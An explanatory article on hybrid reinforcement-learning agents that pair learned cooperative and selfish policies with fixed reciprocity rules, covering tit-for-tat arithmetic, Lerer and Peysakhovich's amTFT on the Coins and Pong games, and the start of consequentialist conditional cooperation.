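# Hybrid agents that combine learned policies with fixed reciprocity rules, and when the rule helps cooperation

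## Social dilemmas, tit-for-tat and the parts of a hybrid agent

In research on cooperation between artificial agents, a hybrid agent is a program that learns how to act in a game but follows a hand-written rule about whether to cooperate. It learns by reinforcement learning, which means trying actions and shifting towards those that bring more reward. The rule is usually some version of tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. Researchers build hybrid agents for social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. They hope the rule will keep a partner cooperating where learning alone would let cooperation collapse. Whether it does depends on the payoffs, the partner, and how well the agent can tell what the partner has been doing.

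### The Prisoner's Dilemma and tit-for-tat

The best-known social dilemma is the Prisoner's Dilemma, which two scientists at the RAND Corporation devised around 1950. Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, retell the story behind the name. Police hold two suspects in separate cells and offer both the same deal. If only one testifies, that suspect goes free and the other serves three years. If both testify, each serves two years, and if neither does, each serves one. Testifying is better for each suspect whatever the other does, so if both reason correctly, each serves a year more than if both had stayed silent.

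Game theorists write the four payoffs as letters. R is the reward each player gets when both cooperate, and P is the punishment each gets when both defect. T is the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and S is the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, T > R > P > S. A further condition, 2R > T + S, ensures that two players cannot do better than steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, distinguish two motives for defecting, greed (T > R) and fear (P > S). Chicken has only greed, Stag Hunt has only fear, and the Prisoner's Dilemma has both.

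Common payoffs are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. In a single round, each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does. Repetition helps cooperation only if the players do not know when the game will end. If they do know, neither has anything to lose by defecting in the last round, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

To find good strategies for the repeated game, the political scientist Robert Axelrod held a tournament in which game theorists submitted programs and each program played all the others. Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, won. It won again in a second round with many more entrants, all of whom knew the results of the first. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod attributed its success to four properties, which later work on hybrid agents calls nice (it never defects first), provokable (it answers a defection),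 forgiving (it returns to cooperating after it has retaliated) and clear (the partner can work out the pattern and adapt to it). Axelrod had expected that being slow to retaliate would help, but he found the opposite. The longer a defection goes unanswered, the more likely the other player is to conclude that defecting is to their advantage.

Those two victories depended partly on which programs entered and how Axelrod scored them, so it is easy to read too much into them. Tit-for-tat never outscores its partner in a match. It does well in a tournament because it gets many partners to cooperate, and the points from those long cooperative runs add up.

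### How much patience tit-for-tat needs

A self-interested player facing tit-for-tat will cooperate only if later rounds matter enough. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much they matter. A point one round from now counts as γ points today, a point two rounds from now as γ², and so on. γ can also represent the chance that another round follows. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, calculates what three replies to tit-for-tat earn with the payoffs above.

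| Reply to tit-for-tat | Payoff per round | Discounted total | γ = 0.6 | γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3, 3, 3, 3, … | R/(1 − γ) | 7.5 | 15 |
| Always defect | 5, 1, 1, 1, … | T + γP/(1 − γ) | 6.5 | 9 |
| Alternate, defecting first | 5, 0, 5, 0, … | (T + γS)/(1 − γ²) | 7.8125 | 13.9 |

At 0.8 steady cooperation is the best of the three. At 0.6 it still beats permanent defection, but alternation beats both, and tit-for-tat fails to hold the partner to cooperation. To find where the change happens, set cooperation against alternation:

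R/(1 − γ) ≥ (T + γS)/(1 − γ²)

Since 1 − γ² equals (1 − γ)(1 + γ), multiplying both sides by it leaves R(1 + γ) ≥ T + γS. Collecting the terms in γ gives

γ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3.

Compared with steady cooperation, the alternating player gains T − R = 2 points when it defects. In the next round it cooperates while tit-for-tat retaliates, and it loses R − S = 3 points. Alternating is therefore better only if the discount factor γ is below two-thirds.

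The same steps for permanent defection give a lower threshold, (T − R)/(T − P) = 1/2. Grim trigger has the same threshold, because it cooperates until the partner's first defection and then defects forever, so a partner cannot profit by alternating. The gap between 1/2 and 2/3 exists because forgiving after one round of retaliation deters less than retaliating forever. Anybody who writes a reciprocity rule into an agent has to choose how long it retaliates. Longer retaliation deters partners who are less patient, but it does more harm whenever the agent retaliates by mistake.

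### Markov games, Q-functions and deep Q-networks

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the players choose between the same two moves every round. Most hybrid agents play a more complex kind of game called a Markov game. It has a set of states (for instance, the possible positions of two players and some coins on a board), and each player has a set of actions and a reward function. A transition function gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and all players' current actions. A policy maps what an agent observes to the probabilities of its actions.

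The Q-function gives the expected future reward of taking a given action in a given state and then following a given policy. It can be calculated by hand for an agent playing against tit-for-tat. Garrido-Merchán treats that agent as facing only two states, one in which tit-for-tat is about to cooperate and one in which it is about to defect. At γ = 0.6, the best policy is worth 7.8125 from the first state and 4.6875 from the second, and the Q-values follow from these two values.

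- When tit-for-tat is about to cooperate, defecting is worth 5 + 0.6 × 4.6875 = 7.8125 and cooperating 3 + 0.6 × 7.8125 = 7.6875.
- When it is about to defect, cooperating is worth 0 + 0.6 × 7.8125 = 4.6875 and defecting 1 + 0.6 × 4.6875 = 3.8125.

An agent that takes the larger value in each state therefore alternates, which agrees with the table.

A learner does not know these values at the start. In Q-learning it keeps an estimate for every pair of state and action and corrects the estimate as it plays. Suppose it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. It then makes the update

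Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state and α is a small step size. The bracket is the difference between what the agent now has reason to expect and what it expected before.

A table of estimates is enough for two states, but a screen full of pixels has too many possible states for a table, so a deep Q-network (DQN) replaces it. A DQN is a neural network that takes the observation as input and outputs one estimate per action. Leibo and colleagues trained small networks, with two hidden layers of 32 units and eight outputs for eight possible actions. Each agent saw a colour image of the part of the map ahead of it. It either acted at random or took the action with the highest estimate, and the share of random actions fell from 100% to 10% over training. It stored its recent experience, 100,000 transitions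 by default, and trained the network on random samples from that store. Each agent treated the other player as part of the environment, although the other player was also learning, so the environment kept changing.

The agent also needs a partner to train with. In self-play it trains against copies of itself, which improve at the same pace as it does. This had worked very well in games such as Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Social dilemmas are not zero-sum, and a partner that gets better at pursuing its own reward may just get better at defecting.

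### Cooperation as a course of behaviour

In a grid world, an agent can step forward, turn or stand still, but no single action is labelled "cooperate", so whether the agent is cooperating shows only over many steps. Leibo and colleagues focused on this point in their 2017 paper, which introduced the term sequential social dilemma for Markov games in which whole policies, rather than single moves, count as cooperation or defection.

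In their game Gathering, two players collect apples for one point each, and every apple grows back after a delay. A player can also fire a beam, and two hits take the other player out of the game for a while. Firing earns no points, but it lets the shooter collect all the apples while the other player is gone. Because a single shot is little evidence of a player's overall behavior, the researchers measured a policy's aggression by how often it fires while both players are present. They counted policies above one threshold as defecting, policies below a lower threshold as cooperative, and those in between as neither.

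To check whether Gathering is a dilemma, the researchers collected peaceful policies from settings where apples were plentiful or removals were short, and aggressive policies from settings with scarce apples and long removals. They then played the policies against each other in every combination and used the average rewards as R, P, S and T. In most of the settings where these values satisfied the inequalities for a dilemma, the game was a Prisoner's Dilemma.

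In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and both earn more if they are close together at the capture. Wolfpack can yield the same payoff matrix as Gathering, but when the researchers gave the agents larger networks, the agents defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. This is because defecting is harder to learn in Gathering, where hitting a moving rival with a beam takes more skill than picking apples, while cooperating is harder to learn in Wolfpack, where hunting as a pair takes more skill than hunting alone. Agents in such games must learn both what to aim for and how to carry it out, and a payoff matrix captures only what to aim for.

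In both games, agents with a higher discount factor (γ), which gives future rewards more weight, also defected more readily, the opposite of what the tit-for-tat arithmetic might suggest. For Gathering, Leibo and colleagues give a likely reason: an agent that removes a rival can collect more apples later. A high γ supports cooperation when a partner will retaliate later against defection, but these learners had no built-in rule for retaliation.

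### Why learners in 2017–18 tended to defect

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, tested whether memory and patience are enough for two learners to discover tit-for-tat on their own in the plain repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each learner remembered only the last pair of moves, so its policy consisted of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible pair. Such a policy can represent tit-for-tat, grim trigger and Pavlov, which cooperates if both players made the same move last time and defects otherwise. Every game started as if both players had just cooperated and ended after each round with probability 0.05, so games lasted twenty rounds on average.

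Lerer and Peysakhovich trained learners by policy gradient, a method that directly adjusts the probabilities of actions to raise reward. They varied the temptation to defect. The learners cooperated robustly only when cooperation was better for each player whatever the other did, which meant the game was no longer a social dilemma.

Impatience cannot explain this. A 0.95 chance of another round works like a discount factor of 0.95. With the payoffs in the experiment, cooperating is then the best reply to tit-for-tat for any temptation payoff up to about twenty times the reward for mutual cooperation. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that human subjects find cooperative strategies under comparable conditions. The trouble was in the learning process. Constant mutual defection is a very simple equilibrium, a state that neither player can improve on alone, and training reaches it from a wider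 range of starting points than it reaches reciprocity.

Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, give a formula that explains the pull toward defection. In their game, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by c and raises the partner's by b. They define a player's degree of reciprocity as the probability that it cooperates after the partner cooperates, minus the probability that it cooperates after the partner defects. Cooperating slightly more raises a player's own long-run payoff only if the partner's degree of reciprocity exceeds c/b. Newly initialised learners hardly respond to their partners, so each has an incentive to cooperate less. Once one player defects regardless of what the other does, its degree of reciprocity is zero, and the other has no incentive to return to cooperation.

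Lerer and Peysakhovich explain why evolutionary simulations of the same game can escape from defection. A few tit-for-tat players in a population of defectors lose one round to each defector they meet, but benefit from a long run of cooperation whenever they meet each other. Two learners that play only each other have no third player using tit-for-tat to cooperate with.

The experiment tested simple pairwise learners from 2017–18, and later learners have done better without a hand-written rule. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) proves that Q-learners can move from constant defection to Pavlov if their initial estimates are optimistic enough. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) shows that training agents against a varied pool of partners can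 produce cooperation. Wolfe and Plotkin found that even purely selfish gradient learners adopt a generous form of tit-for-tat when their learning rates vary enough, though they defect when all learn at the same rate. A fixed rule is therefore one of several ways to steer agents towards cooperation. Its advantage is that its designer knows in advance what it will do.

### The parts of a hybrid agent

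A hybrid agent has at least two learned policies, one for cooperating and one for defecting, and a fixed rule that chooses between them. Designers train the cooperative policy on the players' summed reward, unless they prefer another welfare function (a formula that ranks outcomes for the group). They usually train the defecting policy, which the agent uses to retaliate, on the agent's own reward alone. The cooperative policy is easier to train in one respect. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that maximising a shared sum is equivalent to having a single controller move both players, so the ordinary guarantees that training will converge apply, whereas selfish self-play has no such guarantee in general.

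The second component is the detector, which estimates how cooperative the partner has been. Tit-for-tat barely needs one, because it can observe the partner's last move directly. In a grid game, the players' current positions may not show how they got there. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that in the two games they used, agents that act on the current screen without memory cannot maintain cooperation. The agent has to keep some record of the partner's conduct and decide what counts as a defection. A partner who takes an unexpected route to its own coin has done no harm, but a detector that simply compares the partner's moves with those of the cooperative policy would still register a defection.

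The switching rule uses the detector's estimate to choose a policy. It sets how much cheating the agent tolerates and how long it retaliates before cooperating again. Lerer and Peysakhovich's design, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, retaliates for a calculated number of turns once the partner's estimated gains from cheating pass a threshold. Other designs replace the switch with degrees of cooperation, so the agent cooperates partially when its partner does.

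In a hybrid agent, Axelrod's four properties depend on parts that can each fail. An agent that starts with its cooperative policy is nice only as long as its detector raises no false alarms. It is provokable only if the detector notices a defection and the defecting policy then reduces the partner's reward. Forgiveness comes from the switching rule. Clarity may be the hardest property to preserve, because the partner never sees the rule and has to infer from the agent's movements on the board that its own earlier behaviour caused the retaliation.

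### SelfMatch, Safety and IncentC

Lerer and Peysakhovich used three scores to measure how well an agent keeps these properties. In their definitions, S₁(X, Y) is the first player's average reward and S₂(X, Y) is the second player's when the first follows strategy X and the second follows Y. S₁ and S₂ are unrelated to the sucker's payoff S. C is the cooperative policy and D is the defecting one.

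- SelfMatch(X) = S₁(X, X), the reward a strategy earns against a copy of itself.
- Safety(X) = S₁(X, D) − S₁(D, D), a strategy's reward against a defector, minus what a defector earns there. A strongly negative value means that defectors can exploit the strategy.
- IncentC(X) = S₂(X, C) − S₂(X, D), the incentive to cooperate: how much more a partner earns by always cooperating with the strategy than by always defecting against it.

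Ten undiscounted rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 give these totals:

| Strategy | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | −10 | −20 |
| Always defect | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | −1 | 16 |

Tit-for-tat scores as well when paired with itself as unconditional cooperation does. It loses only one point to a defector, in the opening round, and it is the only one of the three strategies that gives its partner a higher score for cooperating than for defecting. A good hybrid agent should show the same pattern in a Markov game, with a high SelfMatch, a Safety near zero and a positive IncentC. These scores are in each game's own points, so a 16 in this game may not mean the same as a 16 in another.

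IncentC covers only two kinds of partner, one who always cooperates and one who always defects. At a discount factor of 0.6, tit-for-tat has a positive IncentC of 7.5 − 6.5 = 1, but a partner who alternates between defecting and cooperating earns 7.8125 and so has no reason to cooperate steadily. A stricter test is to hold the strategy fixed and train a new learner against it, to see whether the learner finds a way to cheat. A high SelfMatch does not show that the agent would recognise a stranger's cooperation, because a copy of the agent shares its learned policies and detector, while a stranger may cooperate in some other way.

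## Tit-for-tat over two learned policies in the Coins game

Lerer and Peysakhovich's approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT) keeps a running total of what its partner has gained by cheating. Once the total passes a limit, amTFT retaliates for a calculated number of steps. The best evidence that this works comes from Coins, a small game they introduced in the same paper.

### The Coins game

Two players, Red and Blue, move around a 5 × 5 board on which red and blue coins appear at random. A player who steps onto a coin of either colour gets 1 point. If the coin was the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. So the two players together lose a point when Red takes a blue coin, but gain one when Blue takes it.

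On average, these payoffs form a Prisoner's Dilemma. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) calculates the averages assuming that a player picks up a coin at every step and half the coins are red. Two players who leave each other's coins alone average 0.5 points each per step. Two who take everything average zero, because each loses as much to theft as it gains from coins. If only one player steals, the result depends on how many of the victim's coins the thief reaches first. If it reaches half, the thief averages 0.75 (0.5 from its own coins and 0.25 from stolen ones) and the victim averages 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25. Stealing gives a player a higher score whatever the other does (0.75 instead of 0.5, or 0 instead of −0.25), yet both do worse if both steal than if neither does.

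Coins can be much scarcer than one per step. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) uses a version in which each empty square produces a coin with probability 0.005 at each step. Two perfect cooperators can then expect about 50 points between them in 500 steps, or 0.05 per player per step. This makes retaliation slow, because a player loses only a small fraction of a coin on average when the other stops cooperating for one step.

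The game is still in use. *VS-Bench* (2025) includes it, under the name Coin Dilemma, to test vision-language models, which take images as well as text.

### Two rounds of self-play

Before amTFT meets a partner, its designer trains two pairs of policies by self-play. Players trained on their own reward learn to take every coin they can reach, while players trained on the summed reward learn to collect only their own colour. Only the reward has to change between the two rounds. Lerer and Peysakhovich present this as an advantage of the design, arguing that self-play should be able to produce the policies amTFT needs wherever it already produces good players for a competitive game.

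The agent keeps the policies for both players. It moves according to its own policy and judges the partner's moves against the partner's cooperative policy.

### The debit

While amTFT is cooperating, it compares each action of the partner with the action that the cooperative policy would have chosen. If the two differ, it estimates how much the partner gained by the difference. Lerer and Peysakhovich call this gain the debit:

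d = Q₂(s, a₂) − Q₂(s, c₂)

Here s is the current state, a₂ is the action the partner took, and c₂ is the action the cooperative policy would have taken in its place. Q₂ is the partner's expected future reward if it takes a given action in s and both players then follow the cooperative policies.

The agent estimates the two Q-values with rollouts, which are simulated continuations of the game. It copies the current position into a simulator and plays one batch of games in which the partner starts with action a₂ and another in which the partner starts with c₂. After that first action, cooperative policies control both players. The debit is the difference between the partner's average rewards in the two batches.

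Suppose Red is next to a blue coin and steps onto it. Red gains a point at once but may reach its next red coin a little later, so the debit is close to 1. The steps that brought Red next to the coin create no such debit, because in the simulation Red takes one step towards the blue coin, then behaves cooperatively and turns round, gaining nothing. The account therefore jumps when Red takes the coin, and a player who walks past the other's coins on the way to its own is not treated as a defector.

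The debit measures the partner's gain, not the agent's loss. A partner who gave up reward to harm the agent would build up no debit, and amTFT would go on cooperating with it. This does not matter in Coins, where theft always earns the thief a point, but it could matter in a game where players can harm each other at a loss to themselves.

amTFT could retaliate against any positive debit if its value estimates were exact. But its networks only approximate the true values, and a partner may have learned a slightly different way of cooperating, so the agent adds up the debits and retaliates only when the total passes a threshold.

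### How long to retaliate

One round of retaliation is enough for tit-for-tat, but one step of defection in Coins costs the partner almost nothing. AmTFT has to work out a number of steps, k, that will cost enough. If s′ is the state in which retaliation begins, the agent looks for the smallest k such that

V₂(s′, cooperation throughout) − V₂(s′, k steps of defection, then cooperation) > αd.

V₂ is the partner's expected future reward when both players behave as described in the brackets, and rollouts supply these values too. The number α, which is greater than 1, sets how severe the retaliation is: the partner must lose more than α times what it gained. (The main text of Lerer and Peysakhovich's paper prints this inequality with its sign reversed, but the proof in the appendix has it the right way round.)

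Suppose the partner has stolen one coin, so the debit is 1, and α is 2. The partner must then lose more than 2 points. If each step of mutual defection leaves it 0.07 points worse off than a step of mutual cooperation, it would lose 1.96 points over 28 steps and 2.03 over 29, so k = 29. Coins are scarcer in Eccles and colleagues' version, where each player loses about 0.05 points per step of mutual defection, so k would be 41. If somebody picked up a coin at every step, the loss would be 0.5 points per step and k would be 5.

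Those sums leave out discounting. With a discount factor γ, a loss of 0.07 per step over k steps adds up to 0.07(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ), which is always less than 0.07/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, the partner can lose at most 7 points, and defection must last 34 steps instead of 29 to take away the required 2 points. At γ = 0.96, even permanent defection would take away only 1.75 points, which is too little. As in the plain Prisoner's Dilemma, retaliation deters a partner only if its discount factor is high enough.

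A designer can partly get around this limit by making each step of retaliation hurt more. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) does this in its version of amTFT, which has a discount factor of 0.96. The agent retaliates with a policy trained to minimize the partner's reward instead of with the selfish policy.

### The theorem and its assumptions

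Lerer and Peysakhovich prove that, under certain assumptions, a partner's best reply to amTFT is to cooperate while amTFT cooperates and to defect while amTFT retaliates. Because amTFT begins by cooperating, a partner who plays this best reply never triggers retaliation, and both players cooperate throughout.

The proof starts with a partner who cheats once and then returns to the best reply. The partner gains d by cheating and loses more than αd from the retaliation. Since α is greater than 1, it ends up more than (α − 1)d worse off than if it had kept cooperating. A standard result in game theory covers repeated cheating. In a discounted game with bounded rewards, if no single departure from a plan is profitable at any point, no series of departures is profitable either.

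One assumption is that cooperative policies are exchangeable. Several pairs of policies may earn the highest possible total payoff, and exchangeability means that a player from one pair and a player from another would still earn that total together. This can fail, as when two pedestrians meet in a corridor. They pass if both keep left or both keep right, but collide if one keeps left and the other keeps right. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, point out that without exchangeability the players face a coordination problem as well as the social dilemma. The assumption is reasonable in Coins, because the colours determine who should take which coins, but it is much less safe when agents disagree about what cooperation is.

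The theorem also assumes that defecting is a best response for the partner while amTFT is retaliating. AmTFT calculates the partner's loss from retaliation by assuming that both players defect. If the partner had a better response, such as a way to protect its own coins, it might lose less than amTFT calculated, and cheating might leave it better off. Some value of k must also be large enough, which rules out very impatient partners and the last few steps of a game with a known end.

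### Scores on Coins

The theorem assumes exact policies and values. Trained networks have neither, so only experiments can show whether amTFT's guarantees hold in practice. Lerer and Peysakhovich measured SelfMatch, Safety and IncentC for amTFT, grim trigger, and unconditional cooperation and defection.

| Strategy on Coins | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
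| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |

Two unconditional cooperators earn 68 points each, and two unconditional defectors earn 2 each. Defecting against a cooperator raises a player's score from 68 to about 109, so the temptation to defect is about 41 points. The cooperator gets −56, which is 58 less than it would get by defecting too. These scores fit a defector that takes all of its own coins and about three in five of the cooperator's. With 68 coins of each colour, the defector would earn 68 × 1.6 ≈ 109 points. The cooperator would collect 27 of its own coins and lose 2 points for each of the other 41, for a total of about −54.

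AmTFT keeps most of what makes tit-for-tat attractive. Two copies earn 63 each, about 93% of what unconditional cooperators earn. A partner scores 33 points more by cooperating with amTFT than by defecting against it, but 41 points less by cooperating with an unconditional cooperator than by defecting against it. Safety is the weakest of amTFT's three scores. Tit-for-tat loses to a defector only in the opening round, but amTFT goes back to cooperating after every spell of retaliation, and each time a committed defector can steal again before the account passes the threshold. AmTFT loses 16 points this way, a little over a quarter of what an unconditional cooperator loses.

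### Why grim trigger collapses

Grim trigger does no better than constant defection in Coins, although in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma it can deter partners who are too impatient for tit-for-tat to deter. Garrido-Merchán notes that such results depend on perfect monitoring, which means each player can tell with certainty whether the other has defected.

Earlier work on retaliation in Markov games could rely on that condition. *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* (Munoz de Cote and Littman, 2012), which Lerer and Peysakhovich drew on for their grim-trigger baseline, calculated cooperative plans for small grid games and backed them with threats. The players repeat the whole game from the same starting position, so they can carry out a threat in later rounds. In a grid version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the plan gives each player 88.8 points per round,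 compared with 46.5 when both defect. The algorithm gives both players one agreed plan, so any departure from it is unmistakable.

Two separately trained networks have no such plan. A coin two squares up and two squares to the right can be reached by six equally short routes, and two cooperative networks may prefer different ones. A grim trigger that compares actions treats the first harmless difference as a defection and never cooperates again. Even if two cooperators choose different actions on only 2% of steps, the chance that they agree for 100 steps in a row is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%.

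AmTFT also detects that the actions differ, but it then estimates how much the partner gained. If Red takes a different but equally short route, the gain is zero, because Red reaches the same coin at the same time. A clumsy detour lowers Red's expected reward, so it does not look like cheating either. Only actions that raise the partner's expected reward move the debit towards the threshold, and in Coins this mostly means taking the other player's coins. Judging partners by value therefore works where matching their actions fails, because there are many ways to collect one's own coins and the debit treats them nearly alike.

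After a false alarm, amTFT retaliates for a limited time that depends on the size of the debit, whereas a false alarm in the tenth step makes grim trigger defect for the rest of the game. Lerer and Peysakhovich's comparison does not separate the benefit of a better detector from that of forgiveness, since amTFT has both and grim trigger has neither.

In the ordinary Coins game, agents that Stastny and colleagues trained separately with their version of amTFT still cooperated when they met. This independent result suggests that the exchangeability the theorem assumes holds well enough in this game.

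### A selfish learner meets amTFT

In a stricter test than IncentC, Lerer and Peysakhovich kept the amTFT agent fixed and trained a new learner against it on Coins, using only the learner's own reward. The learner came to cooperate with amTFT, but one trained the same way against an unconditional cooperator learned to exploit its partner.

amTFT's rule is fixed during training, so unlike a second selfish learner, it does not drift towards defection. It keeps retaliating against theft for as long as the learner needs to learn the connection. The learner must link a stolen coin to losses spread over many later steps, which is harder than learning from an immediate penalty. The learner still succeeds, which suggests that amTFT keeps some of tit-for-tat's clarity.

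A designer who deploys amTFT does not need to persuade anyone else to adopt it, because another agent trained selfishly against amTFT can learn to cooperate through ordinary learning. This works only if the other agent keeps learning after meeting amTFT, or if its designer has a copy of amTFT to train it against.

### Tolerance and severity

The threshold and α both involve a trade-off. Raising the threshold protects cooperation between honest players, because small errors in the debits cause fewer false alarms, but it also lets a defector take more before the agent responds.

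Because amTFT adds up debits, the right threshold also depends on the length of the game. Suppose each debit has an independent error that averages zero and is typically about 0.05. After 400 debits, the typical error in the total is 0.05 × √400 = 1, the value of a stolen coin. A threshold that is safe in a short game may produce false alarms in a long one.

A false alarm can also lead two copies of amTFT to retaliate against each other although neither cheated first. When one copy retaliates by mistake, the other sees its coins disappear and records a debit against it. Plain tit-for-tat has the same weakness. The SelfMatch score of 63 shows that the damage was limited in Coins.

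Any α above 1 makes cheating unprofitable if every debit is exact and every theft leads to retaliation. Real agents don't meet both conditions, so they need a larger α. If a theft leads to retaliation only with probability q, the expected loss is qαd, and cheating is unprofitable only if q is greater than 1/α. With α = 2, the agent has to retaliate for more than half of all thefts, and with α = 4, for more than a quarter. Raising α compensates for a detector that misses thefts, but it also makes retaliation after a false alarm last longer.

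*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), a collection of multi-agent games, tests agents in Coins with unfamiliar partners that follow fixed reciprocity rules. A harsh partner responds to a single stolen coin with 100 steps of defection. A generous one waits until the other player has stolen three coins within 150 steps, then defects for 150. Some partners add a period of spite, in which they go for the other player's coins first. Agapiou and colleagues describe cooperation as the best reply to all of these partners. Taken literally, though, the generous rule lets the other player steal two coins in every 150 steps without punishment. AmTFT closes that loophole by letting debits accumulate over a longer period, but this also exposes it to accumulated errors.

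Game theorists face a related problem in repeated games with imperfect monitoring, where players see only noisy signs of each other's moves. The folk theorem shows that patient players can sustain a wide range of cooperative outcomes by threatening punishment, and its usual proof relies on grim trigger. *Test-then-Punish* (2026) uses a statistical approach to extend the theorem to imperfect monitoring. The threshold in amTFT is a rougher version of the same idea, because the agent waits for enough evidence before it punishes.

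### Replacing rollouts with a Q-function

Rollouts take a lot of computation because the agent may have to simulate two batches of games for a single suspicious step, and further batches to choose k. Lerer and Peysakhovich therefore also built a version in which a trained network estimates the Q-values directly.

Games between two cooperators include very few thefts and few of the positions that follow one, so a Q-function network trained only on them has little data on the actions a cooperator would avoid. The debit depends on the value of exactly those actions, and the network's estimates of it are unreliable because they are extrapolated from dissimilar examples. Lerer and Peysakhovich had to add off-path training, which covers situations that cooperative play would not normally reach, before the Q-function could replace rollouts.

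The debit is also hard to estimate because it is a small difference between two large numbers. A cooperator in Coins can expect 68 points over a whole game, while a stolen coin is worth about 1. Ignoring discounting, a 1.5% error in either estimate is as large as the theft the agent is trying to detect. Peysakhovich and Lerer list the need for very precise estimates as a drawback of amTFT, along with the amount of computation it requires.

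Stastny and colleagues also found that long rollouts made the debits so variable that the agent detected defections that had not happened. They therefore computed the debit without rollouts, comparing only the immediate rewards from the partner's real action and the simulated cooperative one. They still used 20-step rollouts to choose the length of retaliation. Comparing immediate rewards suits Coins, where a player who takes its partner's coin gets the point at once, but it would miss cheating that benefits the cheater only later, such as shooting a rival in Leibo and colleagues' Gathering.

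### The Pong Player's Dilemma

Lerer and Peysakhovich's second game, the Pong Player's Dilemma, shows that the method can also work from the screen of an Atari game. Two players play ordinary Pong, but a player who scores gets 1 point and the other loses 2. Every goal lowers the pair's total by a point, so they do best together by never scoring. Cooperative policies learn to hit the ball gently back and forth, while selfish ones try to win every rally.

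The Pong scores from the tournament in the original paper's appendix do not exactly match those in its main text, so the Coins results are more reliable evidence. Peysakhovich and Lerer published another set of Pong scores a few months later, using 18 pairs of agents from the original work.

| Strategy on Pong | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | −18.4 | −12.3 |
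| Always defect | −5.9 | 0 | −18.4 |
| amTFT | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |

The pattern is the same as on Coins, though weaker. Two AmTFT agents earn much more than two defectors, but AmTFT's partner gains only 2.6 points by cooperating. A modest change in how the agents play could leave the partner better off defecting.

Peysakhovich and Lerer also tried a risky version in which a goal makes the other player lose 20 points with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, so the expected loss is still 2. AmTFT's IncentC hardly changed, at 2.5, and its Safety was −3.1, but its SelfMatch fell to −3.6. AmTFT evaluates an action by its expected consequences, so it can respond to a defection before the rare large loss occurs, whereas an agent that judges partners by past rewards has to wait for that loss. However, amTFT needs larger batches of rollouts to average out chance.

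### What amTFT has to know

AmTFT needs the partner's rewards as well as its own to train the cooperative policy and calculate debits. Stastny and colleagues note that it needs both sets of rewards in training and in use. It must also observe the partner's actions, and the version with rollouts needs an accurate simulator of the game. Eccles and colleagues add that many situations involve more than two players and more degrees of behaviour than pure cooperation and pure defection.

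With that information, the agent achieves very consistent cooperation on Coins. Eccles and colleagues tested agents that learn to reciprocate during training, and these did better than selfish learners but did not reach amTFT's near-perfect cooperation. The researchers gave no numerical comparison because they had rebuilt the game. They attribute the difference to amTFT's use of policies trained in advance to be purely cooperative or purely selfish, which allow a more precise and more extreme response.

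Coins may also suit reciprocity better than other games do. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) cites a finding by Khan and colleagues that an agent without memory can influence how its partner learns in Coins, because the current position often reveals what the players did before. This is hard to reconcile with Lerer and Peysakhovich's view that agents without memory cannot maintain cooperation in Coins, unless the board reveals enough about past moves for an agent to influence a learner but too little to support a reliable rule. Either way, a small, fully visible board is a fairly easy test for a detector.

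*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) builds on the switch with a simpler version that uses a running sum, a threshold and a fixed number of steps of defection. It is limited to two-player games, where only one other player could have defected, so retaliation cannot hit a bystander.

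## Reciprocating from one's own rewards when the partner is unseen

AmTFT computes debits from its partner's actions, which it can't see in many games. Peysakhovich and Lerer designed a second hybrid agent for such games and called its strategy consequentialist conditional cooperation (CCC). A CCC agent looks only at its own rewards. It cooperates when it is earning roughly what it should earn with a cooperative partner and defects when it is earning clearly less.

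### The threshold

The designer first trains a cooperative and a selfish policy, by the same two rounds of self-play as for amTFT. Simulated games between these policies then give two rates. M is the agent's average reward per step when both players cooperate, and E is its average when it cooperates and the partner exploits it. The threshold lies between them:

T = (1 − α)M + αE

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how lenient the agent is. (It is different from the α in amTFT, which sets how severe retaliation is.) At every step the agent follows the cooperative policy if its average reward so far is above T and the selfish policy otherwise.

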